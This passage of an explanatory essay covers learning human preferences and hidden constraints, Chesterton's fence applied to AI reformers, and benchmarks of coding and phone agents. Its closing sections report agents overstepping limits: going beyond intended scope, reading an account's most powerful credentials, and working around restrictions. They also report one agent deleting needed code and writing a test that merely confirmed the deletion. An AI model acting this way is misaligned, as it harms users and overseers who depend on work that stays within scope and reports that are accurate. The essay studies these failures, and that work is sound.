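Armstrong and Mindermann call the outside assumptions a system needs *normative assumptions*. One is that people have a fixed bias. Another is that people choose well in certain familiar tasks, where the system can measure their reliability and then apply that measurement to harder tasks. Designers can also limit in advance which costs the system may propose.

People's opinions of one another might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, which suggests that they share assumptions a machine could use. But people can agree and still be wrong, like the reformers who despised open fields and the French engineers who thought a flight strip was just its printed text.

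### When the true reason is missing from the list

Now suppose the system's hypotheses no longer include the hidden cost. Its model fixes the short route's advantage at two units, and it can adjust only β to explain why the commuter keeps taking the detour.

The model gives the detour a probability below one half for any β above zero, so the best fit is a β of zero. The system therefore models the woman's choices as random, even though she makes the same choice every morning.

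If a person takes the detour ten times in a row, her consistency shows that the system's model of her is wrong. Someone choosing at random would do this with a chance of 1 in 1,024, while a model that includes the hidden cost puts the chance at 28%. But a system that reports only its best estimate of β doesn't show how badly even that estimate fits her choices.

The error can also spread to choices that the model describes correctly. Suppose the system pools ten trips at the old junction, where she took the detour nine times, with ten trips at a junction that has an arrow, where she took the short route nine times. The two sets cancel out, so β is again zero. The system then ignores the second set, which it could have used to estimate how much she values her time.

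*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes how a robot can detect signs of this failure. The robot estimates β together with the person's goals instead of fixing it beforehand. If β is low for every goal the robot can represent, the problem is probably misspecification. The robot can then stop and ask, or decline to learn from what it has seen.

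The robot represents a goal as a set of weights on features such as speed or distance from a table. Doubling every weight while halving β gives the same predictions, so Bobu and colleagues fix the overall scale of the weights. Otherwise, a low β could simply result from large weights.

In one experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's model included three features: efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When participants tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β, meaning a close fit between the demonstration and a goal, for the correct goal. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the model could not represent, β was low for every goal.

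The warning failed in a third task. The participants again protected their clothes from the coffee, but they started from a different position, and some of their movements also kept the cup well away from the laptop. The robot's model accounted for the cost of bringing the cup near the laptop but not for the risk to clothes, so the robot concluded with high confidence that these people cared about the laptop.

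A fourth task produced something like a false alarm. The robot already had a feature for distance from the table, but by that measure the best movement was to lower the cup to table height at once and then slide it across. Most people lowered it gradually. Their behaviour looked noisy because the feature's designers had a different idea of staying close to the table. A single demonstration could leave the goal uncertain, but all 12 together indicated the right one.

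Bobu and colleagues also tested corrections, where a person pushes the arm while it is moving. The robot compares the actual push, u, with the gentlest push, u*, that would have changed the features it knows about by the same amount:

estimated β = k / [2λ × (|u|² − |u*|²)]

Here k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ is how much she dislikes the effort. If she wants the cup lower, she pushes it straight down, so u is close to u* and β is high. If she pushes mostly sideways and the cup happens to drop a little, most of her effort did nothing to lower the cup, so β is low and she was probably trying to change something else.

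In a further experiment with 12 people, a robot that used this estimate made significantly smaller errors when the corrections concerned something it couldn't represent, such as the angle of the cup, and did no worse when they concerned something it could. Participants noticed less unwanted learning, but the robot still hadn't learned what they wanted, and they didn't rate it as significantly better at understanding or completing the task.

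A low β therefore shows only that something is missing. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a missing goal from a wrong model of how people choose. The commuter's β would fall to zero whether she had a hidden cost or a false belief. They also warn that a richer set of hypotheses makes misspecification harder to detect, because some wrong hypothesis will usually fit the few choices the robot has seen. The remedy is more varied data, because a single wrong hypothesis is less likely to fit all of it.

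### Rules and margins

A forbidden option is hard to distinguish from a high-cost one. The commuter takes the detour with probability 1 if her insurer bans the left turn, and with probability 0.88 if the turn costs her four units. Three detours in a row therefore favour the ban over the cost by only 1.5 to 1, and even 20 in a row favour it by about 13 to 1.

Confusing a mistake with a missing cost can do serious damage. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) classifies the ways a robot can be wrong about which options a person had. Some of these errors do no harm on average, but others lead the robot to believe the opposite of the truth.

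*Inverse constraint learning* infers hidden constraints from the rewarding options a person passes up. In a common version, the system is given the person's goal and trains a simulated agent to achieve it without restrictions. It then compares where the agent and the person go, marks the places only the agent visits as forbidden, retrains the agent to avoid them, and repeats the comparison. For example, if an expert driver always goes round a patch of forest that the agent drives straight through, the driver probably has a reason to avoid it.

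Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that the system learns the *backward reachable tube*, the states from which the car will hit a tree whatever the driver does. This set is larger than the *failure set*, the states in which the car has already hit a tree. A car one metre from a trunk at high speed hasn't crashed, but it is in the tube.

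An expert who never crashes can never have been in a state that makes a crash inevitable, so avoiding the trees means avoiding the whole tube of such states. The tube contains the trees, so avoiding it also means avoiding them. The best way to drive is therefore the same under either rule, and safe demonstrations can't show which rule the driver had in mind.

The second step shows what the learner makes of them. For each state s, the ideal comparison between the agent and the expert gives a score of:

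c(s) = log [how often the agent visits s / how often the expert visits s]

The unrestricted agent visits every state at least occasionally, including the fatal ones. The expert never enters the fatal states, so the ratio of the agent's visits to the expert's is infinite there, and the system marks exactly those states as forbidden. This works only if the expert visits every safe state at least occasionally. Real experts don't, so the system may also forbid safe states that no expert happened to visit. Combining demonstrations from many different journeys reduces this problem.

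Qadri and colleagues checked the result with two simulated cars driving around a circular obstacle. One could turn and change speed quickly, and the other was sluggish. From about 200 journeys by each car, the system learned a larger forbidden region for the sluggish car, although the obstacle was the same. Both regions resembled the tubes that the researchers had calculated separately.

For example, a vehicle travelling at speed v that can slow down at a rate a needs a distance of v² / 2a to stop. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), a lorry that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres, and a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25. A system that watches the lorry learns to keep 40 metres from a wall at that speed, while one that watches the car learns to keep 25, because the distance depends on the vehicle's braking and not on the wall.

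If the car copies the lorry's margin, it brakes 15 metres earlier than it needs to. If the lorry copies the car's, it hits the wall at about 12 metres per second. The danger comes from copying a margin as a fixed number. A planner can avoid the crash by treating the car's forbidden states as forbidden for the lorry too, then using the lorry's own braking ability to calculate that it must start slowing down at 40 metres. Qadri and colleagues find that transfers of this kind generally err towards too much caution.

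Margins learned from people also include human limits. A driver who takes one second to react travels 20 metres before she brakes and needs 45 metres to stop, while a computer that reacts in a tenth of a second needs 27 metres to stop the same car. Similarly, a reserve stock level learned from a shop with two deliveries a week will be too high for a shop with daily deliveries.

Qadri and colleagues suggest learning from several kinds of vehicle and keeping only the states that all of them avoid, to get closer to the hazard itself. The lorry and the car share a margin of 25 metres, and adding a vehicle with better brakes would shrink it further. They leave testing this to future work.

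Earlier methods for learning unknown constraints usually needed an agent to explore, which could mean breaking the very rule it was trying to learn, or a collection of other people's possibly unsafe behaviour. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) avoid both requirements in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. Their method first learns from safe demonstrations how the machine moves, then generates slight variations on each demonstration that would have earned more reward. Because the expert did not take these better-rewarded options, the method treats them as evidence of a limit. In simulated robot tasks, it learned the limits more accurately and led to safer behaviour than existing methods that avoid new exploration.

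The method assumes that the expert's choices are at least locally the best available, so it will treat a mistake as evidence of a rule. A system trained this way on the Shanghai couriers, who preferred nearby stops even when a longer trip would have saved time, might infer that long trips were forbidden. The model with no hidden costs makes the opposite error, treating the commuter's choice as random when the commuter had a good reason for it.

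### Biased people can reveal more

A false belief is especially easy to mistake for a preference. Shaheen, West and Zhang demonstrated this in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, a randomised experiment with 211 people, most of them students. Participants helped plan a route past a series of holes for an elf who wanted a cookie. The researchers told some of them that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery near the edges. Participants never saw the elf move, so they couldn't find out which was true.

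Everyone had the same goal, but the instructions changed how likely people thought the elf was to slip, and this belief influenced which routes they favoured. This happened whether they compared two routes, redrew one or blocked the elf's path. A system that assumed everyone understood the ground correctly might conclude that the people who had heard about slippery edges preferred longer routes for their own sake. The researchers measured the beliefs by asking people to rate the risk of slipping, and a learning system could ask the same question.

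Once a system knows about a bias, it may learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with several kinds of bias, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, and tested how well a program could infer each person's goals. In one set of small artificial worlds, every bias except one was more informative than perfect rationality at some strength of the bias. The exception was modelled on how people perceive gains and losses.

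One example is a driver approaching slower traffic. A rational driver merges and stays in her lane whether or not she likes speed, because passing wouldn't benefit her in the end. A short-sighted driver starts to pass if she likes speed and stays in her lane if she doesn't, so her behavior reveals her preference.

Random errors can similarly help a learning system, because their frequency shows how strongly a person prefers one option to another. A perfectly rational person picks A every time, whether it is better by 0.1 units or by ten. With β at 1, a noisy person picks A 52% of the time in the first case and almost always in the second.

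All of this depends on giving the program the right model of the person's bias. Chan and colleagues found that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy could be worse than ignoring her behaviour and keeping the initial guess. Suppose the commuter prefers the short route by two units, but her false belief pushes her four units towards the detour. A system with no initial opinion must work out which route she prefers, given that the preference is two units either way.

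| What the system has seen | If it assumes noise | If it knows about the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% for the short route | 50% |
| Three detours | 0.2% | 41% |
| Three detours and one short trip | 1.8% | 97% |

The system that assumes noise becomes almost certain of the wrong answer, while the one that knows about the bias learns little from detours because it expects them whichever route she prefers. But a short trip goes against the bias, so it is strong evidence that she prefers that route. In practice nobody knows a person's bias exactly. Chan and colleagues found some evidence that a program that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noise.

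*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how accurate a model of a person must be to infer their goal. It first shows that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, a model can be arbitrarily close to the truth and still lead to a badly wrong goal. The squared error in the inferred goal can exceed half its largest possible value.

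The proof constructs a person whose behaviour differs from the model only at the exact actions in the data. Nobody is likely to behave that way by accident, so Hong and colleagues also looked for conditions that rule it out. The main one is called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, making chocolate more attractive should never lead someone who already prefers it to switch to vanilla. Under that condition:

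average squared error in the goal ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the model

The constant c measures how sharply the condition holds. The model's error is a *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts choices that follow another. Halving that error halves the limit on the squared error in the goal.

This is reassuring for designers who want to improve a roughly correct model, but less so when the model omits a cost. If the commuter takes the detour with probability 0.88 and a model predicts 0.85, the divergence is about 0.004. If the model omits her hidden cost and predicts 0.12, the divergence is 1.52, nearly 400 times as large. The guarantee also covers only goals that the model can represent, which don't include avoiding the strain of a left turn. Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model did little harm in simulations and in a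 moon-landing game with real players, but they also give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

The commuter's goals are unknown, so a system has to assume something about her reasoning to infer them. When the goal is known, researchers can measure the reasoning instead. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang did this for bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025). By law, these judges are supposed to release most defendants before trial while minimising the number who miss court or are arrested again. An algorithm scores each defendant's risk and recommends release or detention, and judges often overrule it.

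A judge might depart from the algorithm's recommendations because she wants to release more or fewer people than its designers did, which isn't an error of prediction. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she releases 80 of 100 defendants, they compare the misconduct rate among those 80 with what it would have been among the 80 with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does will have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm, however strict she is. If the defendants she releases behave better than the algorithm's 80 would have, she predicts misconduct better than the algorithm does.

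Some of the 80 defendants the algorithm picked will be people the judge detained, and nobody can know what they would have done if released. But the court assigns cases almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Among defendants with similar scores, the researchers can track how misconduct changes from strict judges to lenient ones. They then extend that trend to estimate what would happen if a judge released all of those defendants.

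On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better by flipping a coin to decide when to overrule it.

A critic could reply that the unsuccessful judges were pursuing something else. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found evidence of one hidden cost by studying bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. The results fit the idea that judges fear blame if a released defendant commits a crime, and that a recommendation protects them from it.

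A general fear of blame would make a judge stricter, but the comparison at equal release rates already accounts for that. The fear would distort the results only if she feared blame more for some defendants than for others of equal risk. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they separated defendants by race, age, education and severity of the charge, and when they gave more weight to more harmful misconduct. These checks make different goals an unlikely explanation, though they can't cover every motive.

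The successful judges seem to have used information that the algorithm lacked. To test this, the researchers trained a second algorithm to imitate the judges using only the recorded facts. The unsuccessful judges did worse than their imitation, which left out their inconsistency. Edward Bowman's idea about experienced managers would predict this result. The successful judges did better than their imitation, so whatever it left out was useful. In a survey, the successful judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the unsuccessful judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The unsuccessful judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

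Data from one city can't show how common such judges are. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on risk assessment in criminal courts. They find mixed results from comparisons between judges and algorithms, and little evidence about when judges' overrides help. They note that a judge may see a sign of remorse that no database records, but may also be tired.

The two groups of judges in the mid-Atlantic city overruled the algorithm about equally often, at similar levels of risk and for defendants whose recorded characteristics were similar. A system given only the recorded facts and the overrides would have had trouble telling the two groups apart. The researchers could distinguish them because they also knew the law's objective and what the released defendants did next.

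## Should an AI system leave a practice alone until it knows the reason?

A court that banned overrides in that city would prevent many bad decisions, but it would also lose the good ones that one judge in ten was making. Officials could weigh the two because Angelova and colleagues had measured them. Reformers rarely have such figures for a practice that looks useless. The best-known advice for that situation is *Chesterton's fence*.

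### What Chesterton argued

In *The Thing*, the English writer G. K. Chesterton (1929) imagines a fence across a road. One reformer doesn't see its use and wants to clear it away. A more intelligent reformer refuses and tells him to go away and think. If he can come back and explain its use, the second reformer says, "I may allow you to destroy it".

Chesterton argues that people build fences deliberately, so whoever built this one probably had a reason to think it would do somebody some good. A reformer who can't think of a reason has therefore probably overlooked something, and he can't judge whether the reason was a good one until he knows what it was.

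Once reformers know why the fence was built, Chesterton lets them conclude that it never had a good purpose, that its purpose has since become a bad one, or that it no longer serves any purpose. According to The Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Lecture 57*, the book collects essays that he wrote for Catholic publications, and he used the fence to defend the family household. But the argument has no religious premise, and it applies just as well to a shop's spare stock.

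A reformer's failure to see a use for a fence is stronger evidence that it has none if he has looked hard. Chesterton's warning is aimed at reformers who have barely looked. Suppose half of all puzzling fences have a use. A reformer who only glances at a fence might spot an existing use one time in ten, so if he sees none, the probability that there is one falls only from 50% to 47%. If he has questioned all the neighbours and would have found an existing use nine times in ten, the probability falls to 9%.

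A practice can also have a use that nobody intended. The open-field strips may have begun as a fair division of the soil and lasted because they protected the shared grazing. A reformer who knew only the first purpose, and saw that it no longer mattered, could have destroyed the grazing by removing the strips. Reformers therefore need to ask what a practice does now as well as why it began.

### When the reformer is an AI system

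The case for caution is stronger for an AI system that pursues a stated objective. If the objective leaves out what a practice does, the system will calculate that ending the practice does no harm, however much computing power it has. The system can apply Chesterton's rule only if it allows for some chance that a practice does something the objective doesn't measure.

An AI system can also make the same mistake everywhere. Suppose 200 shop managers decide separately whether to drop a safeguard, and each has a 10% chance of dropping one that the shop needs. On average, 20 shops will be unprotected, and the other 180 can help them. If one system decides for all 200 shops with the same 10% chance of error, the average is still 20, but there is a 10% chance that every shop will be unprotected at once.

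Changing all the shops together also makes it hard to tell whether the change caused a later fall in sales, because no shop has kept the old practice for comparison. The same problem made the deaths in Pittsburgh hard to explain. A fast system may finish the change before the first complaint arrives.

However, an AI system can investigate a practice with far less time and effort than Chesterton's reformer. It can read ten years of records in an afternoon, ask thousands of employees the same question, and simulate what would happen without the practice. It therefore has less excuse for not knowing the reason, and it should seldom need to leave a practice alone for long.

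These methods have gaps, though. Records leave out tacit knowledge, and a simulation can't include dangers that nobody has thought of. A manager may also describe the official procedure instead of the real one, as Mackay's host in Amsterdam did with the paper strips.

### What it is worth to find out

Suppose removing a practice would gain 10 units of value, the practice has a 10% chance of serving a hidden function, and finding out for certain would use up 5 units.

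Suppose removing a practice gains 10 units, there is a one in ten chance that the practice serves a hidden function, and finding out takes effort equivalent to 5 units. If losing the function would do 200 units of harm, removing the practice at once is worth 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −10 on average. A system that investigates first removes the practice only if it finds no function, which happens nine times in ten, so investigating is worth 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4 on average. If losing the function would do only 50 units of harm, removing the practice at once is worth 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 5, which is better than investigating.

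| Cost of losing the function | Remove at once | Investigate first | Never remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 60 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 200 | −10 | 4 | 0 |

In general, when a function would be worth keeping if it existed, investigating beats immediate removal if:

cost of investigating < probability of a function × (cost of losing it − gain from removal)

With these figures the two sides are equal when losing the function costs 60, since 0.1 × (60 − 10) = 5.

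The system may not know how much the practice's function is worth. If the loss is equally likely to be 50 or 200, removing the practice at once is worth −2.5 on average, while investigating first is still worth 4. A system that assumed the smaller loss because most practices it had seen were trivial would wrongly remove the practice at once.

Investigating first makes sense more often when it takes fewer resources. If it takes 1 unit instead of 5, it is worth 8 and beats immediate removal whenever the loss from removing a useful practice would exceed 20. If it takes 12, it is worth −3. In that case, when the possible loss is 200, the best choice is to leave the practice alone without learning the reason, even though it is useless nine times in ten.

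The figures so far are for an investigation that always finds the truth. If it instead misses one function in five, and the system removes the practice whenever it finds nothing, the value of investigating drops from 4 to 0.2 when the possible loss is 200. If it misses one in four, the value is −0.75, and the system would do better to leave the practice alone. A quick search of the records that usually finds the reason may therefore not be good enough when the possible loss is large.

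### Trying a removal in a few places

A system can also learn by removing the practice in a few places and putting it back if something goes wrong. Suppose the chain drops the practice in ten of its 200 shops for a year. Running the trial costs 1. If the practice has a function worth 200 across the chain, the ten shops lose 10 before the chain restores it.

If the trial always reveals a function when there is one, it is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 7, which is better than investigating. A trial also works when nobody can say what the practice is for, because the chain only needs to notice the harm.

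But the function may matter in only one year out of ten. If the bad year affects every shop at once, a one-year trial has a 10% chance of including it. The other 90% of the time, the trial goes well, the chain removes the practice everywhere, and the loss comes later. The trial is then worth −9.2, hardly better than removing the practice without one. With these figures, a trial is better than investigating only if it has at least an 83% chance of revealing a function that exists.

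Spreading the trial over more shops helps if their bad years are independent. With ten shops, the chance that at least one has a bad year during the trial is then 65%. More shops don't help with events like the droughts in Scania, which hit the whole province at once.

Some practices can't be restored after a trial without them. Employees forget skills they no longer use, and a supplier may close after losing its orders. Other trials succeed only because the practice continues elsewhere. A shop that gives up its reserve stock can borrow from a neighbour that kept its own, but not once every shop has given up its reserve.

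Two safeguards can also make each other look unnecessary. If a hospital has two backup generators and needs only one, a trial that removes just one of them will go well. A system that tested each generator this way could conclude that both are useless and remove them. To avoid this mistake, it would have to test removing them together, and the number of combinations doubles with every practice it adds.

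### When nobody remembers the reason

Some practices have no reason, or had one that everybody has forgotten. These are the hardest to remove if a reformer must find the reason first, so they can accumulate. This can happen in software projects, many of which now keep a file of standing instructions for *coding agents*, AI systems that write and edit software. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026), Chakrabarti tracked 247,694 such instructions in 1,867 projects and found that the number in a file more than tripled over its lifetime.

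People became less likely to delete an instruction as it got older. If instructions mainly went out of date, people should have been more likely to delete the older ones. Chakrabarti thinks people forget why they added an instruction and are then afraid to remove it. Consistent with this, people deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's. Other explanations, such as people having too little time to tidy a growing file, fit the data less well but may account for part of the pattern.

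This caution didn't last, and about two-thirds of the lost instructions disappeared when someone deleted at least three-quarters of a file in a single edit. Someone who won't remove one instruction without a reason may eventually remove them all without checking any. After these large deletions, the files began growing again, faster than before.

Working out the reasons afterwards can be impractical. Instructions may back each other up, like the two generators, so they may have to be tested in combination. The median file ended with 39 instructions, which can be kept or deleted in about 550 billion combinations.

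Writing down the reason at the start is much easier. In an artificial test, Chakrabarti had AI systems repeatedly edit a list of instructions to meet requirements they couldn't see. Some could attach a note to each instruction explaining why they had added it. After 51 rounds, the lists without notes were 211.3% longer than a reference list, while those with notes were only 1.4% longer. The shorter lists worked as well as the longer ones, but both met only 44% of the requirements. In the real projects, only 0.9% of instructions came with a reason.

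A shop could also record the reasons for its safety margins. If it noted that it keeps eight extra jars because Thursday's lorry is often late, a system could cut the reserve once the lorry became reliable. For old practices without a note, a reasonable compromise is to limit the search for a reason. If a search that would normally find one finds nothing, the system can try removing the practice where that is easy to reverse.

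### Delay, and whose reasons count

Chesterton's rule leaves out the losses caused by waiting. If removing a practice would gain one unit a month for ten months, a five-month investigation loses five units, not counting the effort of the investigation itself. Delay can also hurt people: a children's hospital that spent an extra year studying its handwritten prescriptions would leave its patients exposed to tenfold overdoses for another year. An AI system can shorten the reading, but the nurses it needs to question still have only a few minutes between patients.

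A practice can have a good reason behind it and still benefit only some people. Chesterton wrote only that somebody thought the fence would be good for somebody. Suppose a practice benefits the staff who follow it by 30 units and harms their customers by 100. If an AI system asks only the staff, they will truthfully explain why they need the practice, and the system will preserve something that does more harm than good.

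Knowing the reason doesn't settle whose interests should count for more, either. If the Cameroonian saver's bank made her balance public, her brother might get more help and she would lose control of her money. An AI system that understood both sides should still leave the decision to someone with the authority to make it.

Another objection is that people are already too attached to existing arrangements. In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the *reversal test* to check for this. Under the test, someone who thinks it would be bad either to reduce or to increase something has to explain why the present amount is the best one. If they can't, status quo bias may be the reason for their view.

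For example, a manager with eight jars in reserve may object to cutting the number to six. If she also objects to raising it to ten, she needs to explain what is special about eight. She may have adjusted the number every month for years, trying both six and ten, or any change might mean rebuilding the shelves. Bostrom and Ord accept both answers, since past adaptation and the cost of switching are real reasons to keep the current number.

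They also describe a *double reversal test*. Suppose deliveries become less reliable, and the manager raises the reserve to ten jars to keep the risk of running out the same. Later, deliveries improve. If she would rather keep ten jars and the lower risk than return to eight, she should ask why she didn't want ten before. The effort of moving the jars twice could explain why she didn't, but a belief that eight was ideal could not.

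Chesterton's rule puts the burden of proof on the reformer who wants a change, while Bostrom and Ord's reversal test puts it on the defender who thinks any change would be for the worse. A system can use both. It should be slower to change a number that people were free to adjust but kept returning to, and quicker to test one that somebody set years ago and nobody has touched. The reversal test is less useful for a practice that people either follow or don't, because there is no amount to adjust.

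### How current agents handle unstated limits

In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested whether AI agents respect wishes that a user hasn't stated. For example, a user who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space doesn't want to lose active projects or files that have no backup. Each agent worked on a simulated iPhone, where it could look for clues before acting. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the 205 scenarios.

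That score probably makes the agents look worse than they would in everyday use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter discarded any scenario that all the leading models passed, and the agents couldn't ask the user anything. OpenAI and its rivals have released much stronger models since. But newer models don't always do better on this test. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of the scenarios, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 passed 20.5% and 33.7%. When agents failed in part, a common reason was that they acted before looking for information they could have found.

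The test sometimes rewards an agent for changing a user's setup without knowing the reason for it. In one scenario, a user wants to share a pair of earphones with a colleague, and the phone's sound balance is set far to the right. The agent in the published example calls the balance "skewed" and moves it to the middle, as the scoring rules require. But people may use that setting because they hear better in one ear. The rules don't require the agent to ask about it or to restore it afterwards.

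In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) let agents ask questions and counted how often they did. They gave five models 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a shared folder, and ran each model in four *harnesses* (the software that gives a model its instructions and carries out its actions). In some versions of each task, the instructions left out or were vague about the goal, the background information or the limits on what the agent could do. When the instructions were complete, agents kept to the limits in 98.7% of runs.

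| Gap in the instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the limits | Asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 31.8% |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 5.8% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 4.9% |

An agent can finish a job without noticing that it doesn't know the limits, whereas not knowing the goal would soon leave it stuck and give it an obvious reason to ask. It can't see a hidden constraint the way Chesterton's reformer sees the fence, so it has to consider what it might break before taking a step that looks harmless.

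Some of the forbidden material should have made an agent hesitate, even if nobody had told it the rule. In one storage task, an agent read the account's most powerful login credentials. It didn't read them in any of the runs where the instructions stated the limits.

How often agents asked depended heavily on the harness. When the limits were missing, the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro asked for clarification in 25.7% of its runs in the NullClaw harness and in none of its runs in OpenClaw. A model's failure to ask therefore depends partly on how developers set it up. Users would tire of being asked about everything, so the calculation above is a better guide to when to ask, and agents should ask first about the steps that could do the most damage.

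*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) also found that agents consistently went beyond the scope the user intended when instructions for managing software systems were incomplete. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had often worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

### Agents that keep useless code

The same kinds of agent also leave in place things they should remove. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026) looked at software repairs that required deleting particular lines. The models edited the right file for more than 92% of those lines but deleted the lines themselves only 44.6% to 51.6% of the time.

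When researchers added 12,800 examples of deletion to a small model's training data, its tendency to keep unwanted code fell by 13.9 percentage points on a test of deletion, and it also got better at fixing real software faults. If the model had been keeping code for a good reason, such as caution about old code whose purpose had been forgotten, more practice at deleting should have made its repairs worse.

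*RepoClean* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find and delete old code without damaging anything else. It restored code that programmers had removed from 34 real projects, which broke some of the projects' automatic tests. The best of seven models, GPT-6 Astra, got every test to pass in 23% of the 200 tasks, although it deleted 76.2% of the old code on average.

On a smaller set of 40 tasks, the researchers gave three models repair requests that didn't mention old code. The share of old code the models deleted fell by 28 to 37 percentage points, while the share of broken tests they repaired changed much less. Leaving the old code in place often did little immediate harm, and a user who had asked only for a repair might prefer a small change, but the leftover code makes the next repair harder.

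The agents also deleted code that the projects needed. All seven models broke tests that had passed before. This happened in 115 runs, and in 72 of those the model also fixed something. In one case, Kimi K3 deleted a necessary function and wrote its own test to confirm that it was gone. The test passed, but it didn't check whether anything still depended on the function.

Yuan and colleagues erased each project's history, so the agents couldn't look up who had added the code or why. They also couldn't search online. The test is therefore a fair measure of how well agents trace dependencies, but it removes the easily checked records that should help an AI system apply Chesterton's rule. To test the rule more fairly, researchers could give half the agents the full history and see whether they read it before deleting anything.

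Agents can be just as uncritical about unfinished work. *SWE-Residual* (2026) had them continue software tasks that an earlier attempt had left unfinished. In 58.9% to 88.2% of the failed continuations, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start, although the agents could pass most of those tests when they began from scratch. Most of the faults remained even though every agent had looked at the earlier changes.

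Following an outdated instruction can lead an agent to replace a practice that still works. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested two agents by giving them instruction files that no longer matched the projects' working code. Codex CLI rewrote the code to fit the old instructions in 20 of 80 runs, and the projects' original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Claude Code never rewrote existing code, but its new code nearly always followed the outdated file.

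When the researchers then added one sentence to the instructions, Claude Code followed the existing code in 94.4% of its choices, up from 7.5%, and Codex CLI did so in 88.3%, up from 0.8%. Codex CLI also stopped rewriting working code altogether. Both agents reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs, so the projects' owners could decide whether the file or the code was out of date.
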